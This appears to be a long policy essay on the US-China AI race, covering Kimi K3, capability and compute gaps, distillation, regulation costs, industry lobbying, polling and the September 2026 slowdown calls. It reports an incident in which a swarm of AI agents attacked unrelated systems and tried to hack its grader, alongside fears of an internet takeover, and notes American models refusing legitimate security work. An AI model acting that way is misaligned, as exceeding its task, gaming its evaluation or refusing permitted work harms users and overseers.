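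Axios suggests that he was answering Anthropic, which had asked in June for a law with real enforcement powers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish the results and let an independent evaluator check them.

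Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases, but left open how. One option was an agency that could seek fines, stop a developer from releasing more models until it had corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggested that the agency might have to go to court first and could act only on a fixed list of violations.

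Sacks's description of this proposal as pre-approval is not quite accurate, since no official would have to approve each model before release. His worry that it would amount to licensing in practice is more reasonable, because a company that feared a ban might well wait for a hint from the agency before releasing anything.

K3 is poor evidence that such rules had made America lose its lead, because the rules did not exist yet. Congress had not adopted Anthropic's proposal, and the agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary review in Trump's order. Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied that China was closing the gap, but not because of too much American regulation (Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*). The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who agreed with Sacks about K3, named American immigration policy as another possible cause, saying it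 was "scaring away brilliant talent", according to TNW.

Marcus also thought the United States should consider working with China on AI for the global good. That doesn't follow from his point about regulation, because two countries can be equally advanced in a technology without either wanting to cooperate. He would need separate evidence about Beijing's intentions.

Sacks could reply that his warning was about the future, and that a narrow lead leaves less room for delay. He also said that K3 had fixed 15 security bugs that Fable and OpenAI's coding tool Codex had refused to work on. The security specialist Alex Stamos replied that the administration's own "freak out", which Sacks had defended, had forced companies to make their safeguards so strict (Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*). Whoever was to blame, the example supports part of the effect claim, because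 a customer whose American model refuses legitimate work has a reason to try a Chinese one.

American regulators can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, so US approval rules would not protect against K3. This limits the benefit of acting alone, as Sacks implied, but it is also an argument for an agreement that includes China.

### How many months behind

Most estimates from the spring of 2026 put Chinese models about half a year behind US ones. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave that figure to a congressional commission in April (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). That month, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told a House committee that people generally put the gap at about seven months, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war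 heats up* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)).

After K3 came out, the newsletter Interconnects cut its estimate of the general gap from six to nine months to perhaps three to five. But the blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model did better on benchmarks than it would in practical use, and noted that its preliminary score on an index of overall ability was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. According to *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026), Moonshot itself conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

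*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government study of K3's hacking ability, found a much larger gap. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most capable American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In the other, models had to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

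K3 finished the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems without human help once someone had given it a way in. However, they used only a few tests, and the network had no defenders. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model strong on narrower technical tasks, including some that required breaking into several machines.

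The gap in hacking ability narrowed quickly after that. In September, an American developer found that a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on the Zhipu model in November. Their chairmen concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds" in critical areas such as cybersecurity.

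Their example implies a lag of about five months, not much less than six. Access to the technology has changed more than the lag. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, but anyone can download Zhipu's model and, according to the chairmen, remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. By restricting access, Anthropic gave defenders about five months to repair their systems, and no American rule could have given them longer.

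### The gap in compute

The United States has a far larger lead in compute. David Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute, cited estimates that Huawei would produce about one to two percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's (Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*).

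Feith testified in June that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, then on sale for three months, still lagged behind a chip Nvidia released in 2022. He added that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have said publicly that limited access to advanced chips is the main constraint on their ambitions.

Neither figure covers all the computing power that Chinese developers can use. They also use smuggled American chips and rent time on chips in other countries. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute through 2025, by one estimate that Feith cites. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

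Even with those chips, China has much less compute than the United States, so a lag of only a few months needs explaining. Chinese engineers may be using their compute well, and they also learn from American models.

### What Chinese companies copy

Developers can copy the abilities of a rival's model through distillation. They send the stronger model a huge number of questions and train their own model on its answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, but American developers forbid distillation of their models by competitors.

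Lohn told the commission that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all accused Chinese developers of training copies on the outputs of American models. Anthropic named Moonshot as one of these developers and alleged that the campaigns used millions of exchanges with American models (Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026)). In April, the White House described tens of thousands of proxy accounts that hid who was querying the models. The November report by the House committees says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts.

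These accusers have an interest in the claim, since the companies want protection from cheaper rivals and the committees want tougher controls. But several of them describe the same methods, and Chinese companies probably would not have ignored such a cheap source of training data. Zvi thought Moonshot would use it even if it helped only a little.

It is harder to establish how much distillation helps. The House committees say that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, because the public versions of American models often refuse to write attacks, which leaves little to copy. But Zhipu's progress by September shows that a Chinese company could overcome this weakness within months, whatever method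 it used.

American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used outputs from an earlier Kimi model to refine its own model, Inkling, and the coding company Cursor built a model on the same Kimi version, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Moonshot had published that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had not agreed to let anyone train on theirs. It is still unclear whether distillation without permission breaks American law. Lohn listed statutes on hacking, copyright and economic espionage but was not certain that any applied.

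The more Chinese developers depend on copying American models, the less they gain when American companies delay a release. A company that needs an American model's answers to train its own next model can't start until the American model is available, so a later American release would delay it too. Yet people who stress Chinese copying often also say that any American delay lets China catch up. Copying could still bring Chinese developers close enough to overtake American ones with their own research.

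### Whether China is racing toward general AI

Lohn told the commission that China "appears to be competing in a different AI race". He said American companies want the most capable systems at almost any cost and hope to build general AI that can improve itself. Chinese companies want their models to be widely used, so they give away ones that are good enough for most purposes. As evidence that Beijing is not set on building the most advanced AI first, he noted that China had bought none of the advanced American chips recently cleared for sale, even though its developers were short of them.

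The House committees also describe a Chinese strategy of spreading its AI abroad, though they find it more threatening. They report that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy wrote about combining cheap exports with ties that customers would find hard to break.

Rohit Krishnan doubts that anyone should rely on this reading. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, on his blog Strange Loop Canon, he points out that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, and that the Chinese government has moved money very quickly in the past when it saw a strategic opportunity. Even if Beijing isn't racing toward general AI today, an American breakthrough could change its mind within months.

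How much a rule harms the US depends on which kind of race it is in with China. If China is competing for customers, a review before release does some harm, because a Chinese product can win the market while an American one waits. If China is racing toward general AI, the outcome depends on how fast each side can develop its next system. A company can keep training that system, and use its finished model internally, while officials test the version it wants to sell. The dominance doctrine, which holds that a few months' lead in research could decide everything, is therefore a weaker argument against Trump's order than it looks.

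### What a delay would cost

The size of the effect also depends on whether the rule delays releases or slows research. The following illustrative calculation starts with Mahmood's figure of seven months and assumes that, without new rules, both countries would progress at the same speed.

If the government held every American model for 90 days, the American lead in released models would fall from seven months to four and stay there. The delays wouldn't accumulate, because companies would train their next models during the review, so each model would come out three months later than it otherwise would have. A 30-day review would leave a lead of six months.

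If a rule slowed American research by ten percent, American companies would make only 10.8 months' worth of progress each year, and so lose 1.2 months of their lead. After two and a half years they would have lost as much of their lead as they would from the 90-day review, and after almost six years the lead would be gone.

These results assume that Chinese companies carry on as before. If they depended entirely on American releases and always matched them seven months later, neither rule would shorten the lead. If only half their progress depended on American models, the 90-day review would shorten the lead by about a month and a half, and the slower research would shorten it by about 0.6 months a year.

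The US also keeps its lead if the rules bind both countries and both obey them. If each country requires a review that delays every model by three months, the gap stays the same. If both slow their research by ten percent, China needs nearly eight months to make the progress that used to take it seven.

| American lead in months, starting from seven | Only the US is bound, China progresses independently | Only the US is bound, China follows US releases | Both countries are bound and comply |
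|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 90-day review | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 10% slower research, after one year | 5.8 | 7 | about 7.8 |
| 10% slower research, after five years | 1 | 7 | about 7.8 |

The effect of a purely American rule would probably fall between the first two columns, since Chinese companies copy but also do their own research. If China accepted a treaty and cheated, the result would move back toward the first column.

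If Interconnects is right that the US lead is now three to five months, a 90-day review could use up nearly all of it, at least for products on the market. That is a good reason to prefer 30 days. The calculation also leaves out research that depends on releases, and a company that needs revenue or feedback from one model to build the next would lose more than three months.

### Scott Alexander's argument and the objections

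Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about superintelligence and wants the United States to stay ahead of China, argued in 2025 that safety rules could hardly affect the outcome of the AI race between the two countries. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he looked at bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic dangers and report the results.

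He estimated that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, or a tenth of one percent of the $25 billion it would take, at minimum, to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would bring the total to about one percent, and he allowed another one percent for later demands, such as outside audits and devices that report where chips are. The United States had about ten times as much compute as China, so after paying for all this it could still train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best.

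Alexander also estimated that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. On that basis, the drop from 10 to 9.8 would shorten the US lead by three to six days. Rules that doubled the cost of training would shorten it by roughly four to seven months.

He thought export controls mattered far more. By the figures he used, smuggling could cut the American advantage in new compute from 31-fold to tenfold, and open chip sales could cut it to about twofold. Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and tracking chips would make smuggling harder. Anthropic's later framework would similarly have developers report distillation attacks to the government and to one another.

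Krishnan agrees with most of this but thinks Alexander measured the wrong thing. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and he says they slow the company by far more than their 2.5 percent share of the staff suggests. Reviews make people wait for one another, and ambitious engineers may not want to work where compliance takes up their time. He also expects rules to grow once they exist, as financial regulation did after 2008. His claim about Facebook is an impression rather than a measurement, but he is right that budgets don't measure time spent waiting. The dispute over Trump's order was about a 90-day delay, which would barely affect Alexander's percentages.

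K3 came within a few months of the American frontier, which should not have happened if ten times the compute gave America a lead of one to two years. Either compute is worth less time than Alexander thought, or copying cancels much of the advantage. The American lead is therefore smaller than he assumed, although losing a few days would still be minor by comparison.

Several Astral Codex Ten readers thought Alexander's estimate of one percent was much too low for the stricter proposals. One said that chip tracking would force companies to redesign how they sell chips and run data centers. Another mentioned a limit on the computing used to train any new model, which would hold the United States back more each year as it built more data centers. Alexander's estimate does not cover such a limit. He had already addressed fears of a complete halt, noting that most people who discuss a pause want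 a mutual one.

One commenter distinguished "light" rules, which a country can sensibly adopt alone, from "heavy" ones, such as an order to stop advancing the frontier, which make little sense without an international agreement. A voluntary 30-day review is clearly light. Anthropic treated a general slowdown as heavy when it said in June that it would not pause alone and that any slowdown had to be coordinated worldwide. Its proposal to let an agency block models is harder to classify, because the burden would depend on how often the agency used that power and how long each case took.

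## Industry advertising about China and what voters say

Since 2024, technology companies and investors have paid for advertising to tell Americans that regulating AI would help China. Nearly all of it concerns state and federal laws, not treaties. Most Americans say they want their country to lead in AI, but when pollsters ask them to choose between that and stricter rules, they tend to prefer stricter rules. Researchers have rarely tested whether the China argument changes people's minds.

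### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. These developers would have had to guard against catastrophes such as a biological attack, and could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website against the bill. On the site, the firm warned that the bill would let China take the lead and offered Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

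State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill, called the firm's statements "inaccurate" and "highly inflammatory". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in a letter that it was not fearmongering. It argued that Chinese companies were quickly catching up with the best American models, so this was "the worst time to be introducing unproven and arbitrary burdens". It also warned that developers might leave for other states or countries, including China. The firm disclosed that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, and presented this as a reason to trust its knowledge of the industry.

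The point about catching up has held since then, as Kimi K3 showed, but the warning about developers leaving is weaker, because a company that wants to escape a Californian law doesn't need to go to China. The letter's examples of companies that had moved or expanded outside California were Apple, HP and Tesla, which went to states like North Carolina and Texas.

China was only one of the opponents' arguments. Fortune (2024) reported that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill, and that critics said its language was vague and it would hurt startups and open-source developers. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, described Andreessen Horowitz's part in the bill's defeat as a "winning crusade". The bill was defeated even though polls during the campaign suggested that 77 percent of Californians supported it.

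### American Edge and OpenAI

The American Edge Project has made the same argument nationally. Meta gave it $38 million in its 2019 and 2020 financial years. The group took in another $47.5 million in 2021–22 from donors it is not legally required to name.

Between February and June 2024, a Meta-funded group spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook advertisements, which at least six million people saw, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. One called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", which could mean that a law would help China by accident or that the people who wrote it are on China's side. The advertisements didn't specify which laws they opposed, so readers couldn't check either claim. A template letter warned that China was extending its lead in AI patent filings, but these are a poor measure of how good a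 country's models are.

A much more expensive television advertisement followed in May 2025. Axios (2025) reported that American Edge put a seven-figure sum behind it. The group told viewers that "America can't lose this race to China" and that the future belonged to the country that dominated "both open- and closed-source" AI. The mention of open-source AI suited Meta, which published its Llama models for others to use.

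Doug Kelly, the group's chief executive, defended the 2024 campaign as a way to inform people about a real threat. He said China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader, and that intelligence officials had long warned of the danger. "It matters greatly which country builds the future," he said. Even if all of this is true, it leaves open how much a particular safety law would slow American companies.

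OpenAI used the argument in lobbying, not advertising. In its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, which mentioned China more than 30 times, OpenAI justified its requests by contrasting American AI "built on democratic principles" with authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party, according to Transformer. The contrast supports the request for more data centers better than the request for looser copyright rules. More data centers would directly increase the computing power available to American developers, but looser copyright rules would save OpenAI money even if China had no AI industry. The company could reply that Chinese developers don't wait for permission to use a text.

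### Super PACs and paid influencers

The largest sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited money and spend it independently of candidates. It has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Joe Lonsdale, who accused China of trying to use the American left, also backs the group. At its launch, the group promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", Fortune (2025) reported.

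Its election advertising has said much less about this. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that advertisements from Leading the Future's network and its main rival often didn't mention AI. One group funded by Leading the Future praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, while another promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". An advertisement for Gober did mention investing in Texan technology to "defeat China", but not AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). The network's strategists would presumably have used the China argument against AI rules more if they had thought it won votes.

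The rival network is Public First, which supports AI safety rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for and against one New York Democrat, Alex Bores. As voters grew angrier about data centers and jobs, the networks cut back. Only five percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

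Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But the results are poor evidence of how voters respond to the China argument, because many of the advertisements did not mention AI.

Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, runs ads about policy rather than candidates. It wants federal rules in place of differing state laws, and it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The group does not have to name its donors.

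In 2026, *Wired* reported that Build American AI was also behind payments to social media influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat. The campaign encouraged them to discuss risks to jobs, data privacy and national security, according to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Before Build American AI launched, Leading the Future's heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told Axios that the nonprofit would promote AI's benefits for workers and challenge misinformation from "ideological groups trying to undermine the nation's ability to lead". They were accusing the groups of intending the harm, which goes further than the effect claim.

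In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* used tracking links to identify more than 80 influencers on X whom the marketing firm Urban Legend had probably paid to promote articles, most of them favorable to the AI industry. Several of the campaigns supported selling Nvidia's chips to China. One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, but most disclosed nothing. Urban Legend, which works for many clients, declined to comment.

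A commercial interest does not make any of these messages false. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz would have reason to oppose costly rules whether or not the rules helped China, so their claim that the rules help China is little evidence either way. The same caution applies to Anthropic, which sells AI while funding a campaign to regulate it. Opponents of SB 1047 argued that strict rules would protect the market leaders from smaller competitors.

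### Legislators and voters

The argument is common among legislators. Abiri cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". American Edge has tried to reach legislators by sponsoring newsletters for Washington insiders. But senators had other reasons to worry about China, so their agreement doesn't show that the advertising worked.

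Polls of voters seem to contradict one another, mostly because they ask different questions. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded that the public gives a "resounding yes" when asked if AI is a contest the country must win. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most voters would rather have stricter rules.

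RAND asked people to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose at least 6. The answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned they would be if China led. RAND didn't ask people to weigh US leadership against anything else, so a high score doesn't show what they would give up for it.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used verbal answers instead of a numerical scale, and the public sounded less enthusiastic than in RAND's survey. Forty-three percent called US leadership extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not at all important. Someone who answers "somewhat" might well choose a 6 on RAND's scale, so both surveys could reflect the same opinions. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to call leadership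 extremely or very important (54 percent to 34), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

In a Change Research survey that Swartz describes, a majority of voters chose stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China, and more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. The word "potentially" makes that loss sound uncertain. A supporter of the dominance doctrine would say the real trade-off is between safety rules and preventing permanent Chinese superiority, and voters might answer differently if asked about that.

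The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned another poll, which found that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that America's lead over China in technology is important (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The coalition represents people whose work AI threatens, so it had an interest in that result. The finding also compares support for separate statements, so a respondent could have agreed with all of them.

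The University of Maryland's survey comes closest to a real debate, because its respondents read briefings and arguments that experts on both sides had reviewed. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports their views on regulating AI that makes important decisions about people. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while between 77 and 84 percent found the arguments in favor convincing. In the end, 79 percent wanted such AI to pass a government test before anyone used it.

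The same survey asked about an international treaty to ban weapons that can fire without human control. One argument against it was that enemies could gain the upper hand if the United States and its allies accepted limits. This argument applies the effect claim to weapons, though it doesn't mention China. At least 60 percent of respondents found each argument against the treaty convincing, but 74 percent still wanted the United States to work for a ban and an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed.

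That is good evidence that people can take the effect claim seriously and still support a treaty. The finding may not apply to frontier models, since a weapon that chooses its own targets is easier to oppose than a chatbot. Support had also fallen from 81 percent in 2024.

| Survey | Sample | Sponsor or publisher | What respondents had to weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 Americans, spring 2025 | RAND, with its own income and gifts | Nothing; they rated the importance of leading |
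| Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 adults, July–August 2025 | University of Maryland | Arguments for and against each proposal |
| Human Artistry Campaign poll (Jones) | Americans, published March 2026 | A coalition of creative organisations | Nothing; the poll compared support for separate statements |
| Change Research (Swartz) | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Change Research | Stricter rules against possibly losing the lead |
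| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | Pew Research Center | Nothing; they rated the importance of leading |

### Wanting both leadership and rules

In March 2025, a Change Research survey found that majorities supported keeping America's lead in AI and slowing China's AI development. In the same survey, a majority preferred stricter domestic rules even if American companies became less competitive. These views are consistent, because a person can want both American leadership and stricter rules but care more about one when they conflict.

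Voters may also think the country can protect its lead in other ways. In an older poll of 1,040 voters that Time reported, 63 percent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China, and 14 percent disagreed. Most also preferred developing AI with guardrails to giving the industry free rein. Someone with these views wants to restrict both American companies and China's access to American technology, which is roughly Anthropic's position.

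Others may doubt that the United States leads in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced and only 12 percent thought the United States was, although nearly all estimates made that year put American companies ahead. A warning that regulation would end America's lead is less persuasive to people who think China is already ahead. It could also make them more anxious to catch up, and Pew's results don't show which reaction is more common.

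The industry's recent campaigns can't have created this impression, because many Americans already held it in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report published that year by researchers then at Oxford, found that 52 percent of Americans rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46 percent said the same of US research.

### National or international rules

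Most of these polls asked about American laws. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people care who makes the rules. They surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, about 2,000 in each of seven countries. Each respondent compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. The researchers measured how much each feature mattered by counting how often people chose proposals that had it.

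Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Each of the other two features made about a quarter as much difference. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety.

Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation. Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Americans therefore don't seem to support or oppose a rule merely because it is international, so the administration probably loses few votes by rejecting global governance.

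The Chinese result fits poorly with the claim that international regulation is a Chinese cause, though Beijing's diplomacy doesn't have to follow public opinion. The proposals also didn't mention China's role in writing the rules or the chance that it would cheat, which are what the accusation is about. Mentioning either might have changed the American answers.

### Experiments on the message

A poll can show what people think after years of hearing about China, but not whether an advertisement changed their minds. To find that out, researchers have to show a message to people chosen at random and compare their answers with those of people who didn't see it. Researchers have seldom tested the China argument this way.

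The closest test is the one in GovAI's 2019 survey. All respondents first read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some of them then read one of three short news articles:

- The first quoted a national security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race could cause a catastrophic war.
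- The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

The article about staying ahead, which most resembles today's advertising, made little difference. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by what GovAI describes as 27 percent. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). In the 2025 and 2026 polls, people likewise wanted both to compete and to be careful.

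The experiment is old, and it tested only one short article about military spending. Years of television advertisements and influencers' posts could have a larger effect, especially now that ChatGPT has made AI familiar. All the respondents had already read about an arms race, so they may have learned little from the first article.

No newer randomised test of the China argument appears to have been published by early December 2026. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how voters react to a candidate's policies. It was run for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal laws that would block state regulation of AI. Support for making AI companies liable for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Toscano and Stone also showed voters a quotation from David Sacks, without naming him, in which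 he wanted to "do everything we can to help our companies win". The quotation didn't mention China, and 35 percent of voters agreed with it while 21 percent disagreed.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk using dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show how they feel about a script as they hear it. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and it didn't assign messages at random. The opposing script promised better health, more food and a stronger economy, and Engagious does not list a warning about China among the script's arguments.

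China still came up in the focus groups. Conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. This is the effect claim, though comments from a few men can't establish how common it is among voters. Most of those who raised it supported a binding international agreement rather than concluding that the United States should avoid rules.

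## The September 2026 calls for a slowdown and Beijing's response

On the morning of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay that called for a slowdown in the development of frontier models and asked Washington to keep advanced chips away from China. Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, publicly supported the call for a slowdown the same day. In 2025 OpenAI had cited China when it asked the US government for looser rules. Within two days of the essay, President Trump said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and a Chinese state newspaper called the essay a plan to contain China.

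### What the executives asked for

Pressure for a slowdown had been growing inside AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They noted that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, 2026).

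Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that progress has sped up drastically since the summer because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He doesn't want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each one safe, and he proposes three steps:

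1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
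3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take the problem of verifying compliance seriously.

Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk also called on companies to slow frontier development, but it attributes the warning about a Chinese advantage only to Amodei.

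A slowdown could benefit whichever company is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Commercial interest explains Altman's support less well, since Karpf thinks Anthropic is beating OpenAI.

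### How a slowdown and chip controls fit together

Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei's reasons, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), are that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party might lose control of their systems, and that if they kept control, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei concludes that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

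Amodei therefore wants Washington to keep China from buying powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. He also wants tougher action against smugglers, and an end to Chinese developers' use of foreign data centers over the internet (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). But he also writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

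These positions are compatible if American companies can use their lead over China to slow down and work on safety. Chip controls lengthen the lead by slowing Chinese developers, but it is still shorter than the delay Amodei wants. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, whereas most estimates from the spring put the US lead at about half a year. With a lead of seven months, American companies could slow down by seven months at most, which would use up the lead. To gain even one year, they would need another five months from tighter controls or from China slowing down too.

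Amodei has become somewhat more hopeful about China. Earlier in 2026 he wrote that if the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he couldn't see how anyone would convince them to stop. He still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November. He also says again that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

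### Where critics see a contradiction

Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the problem as Beijing would see it: if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" An equal slowdown would keep China behind for as long as the agreement lasts. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that makes it permanently second, and that Washington must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal.

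The United States could use chip controls in such a negotiation by offering to relax them in return for restraint that it could verify. But in his November essay, Amodei wants to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If the controls will stay whatever China does, they give it no reason to agree. Beijing might still want to cooperate because it fears its own AI systems, and some measures, like warning each other about accidents, don't require it to accept staying behind the United States in AI.

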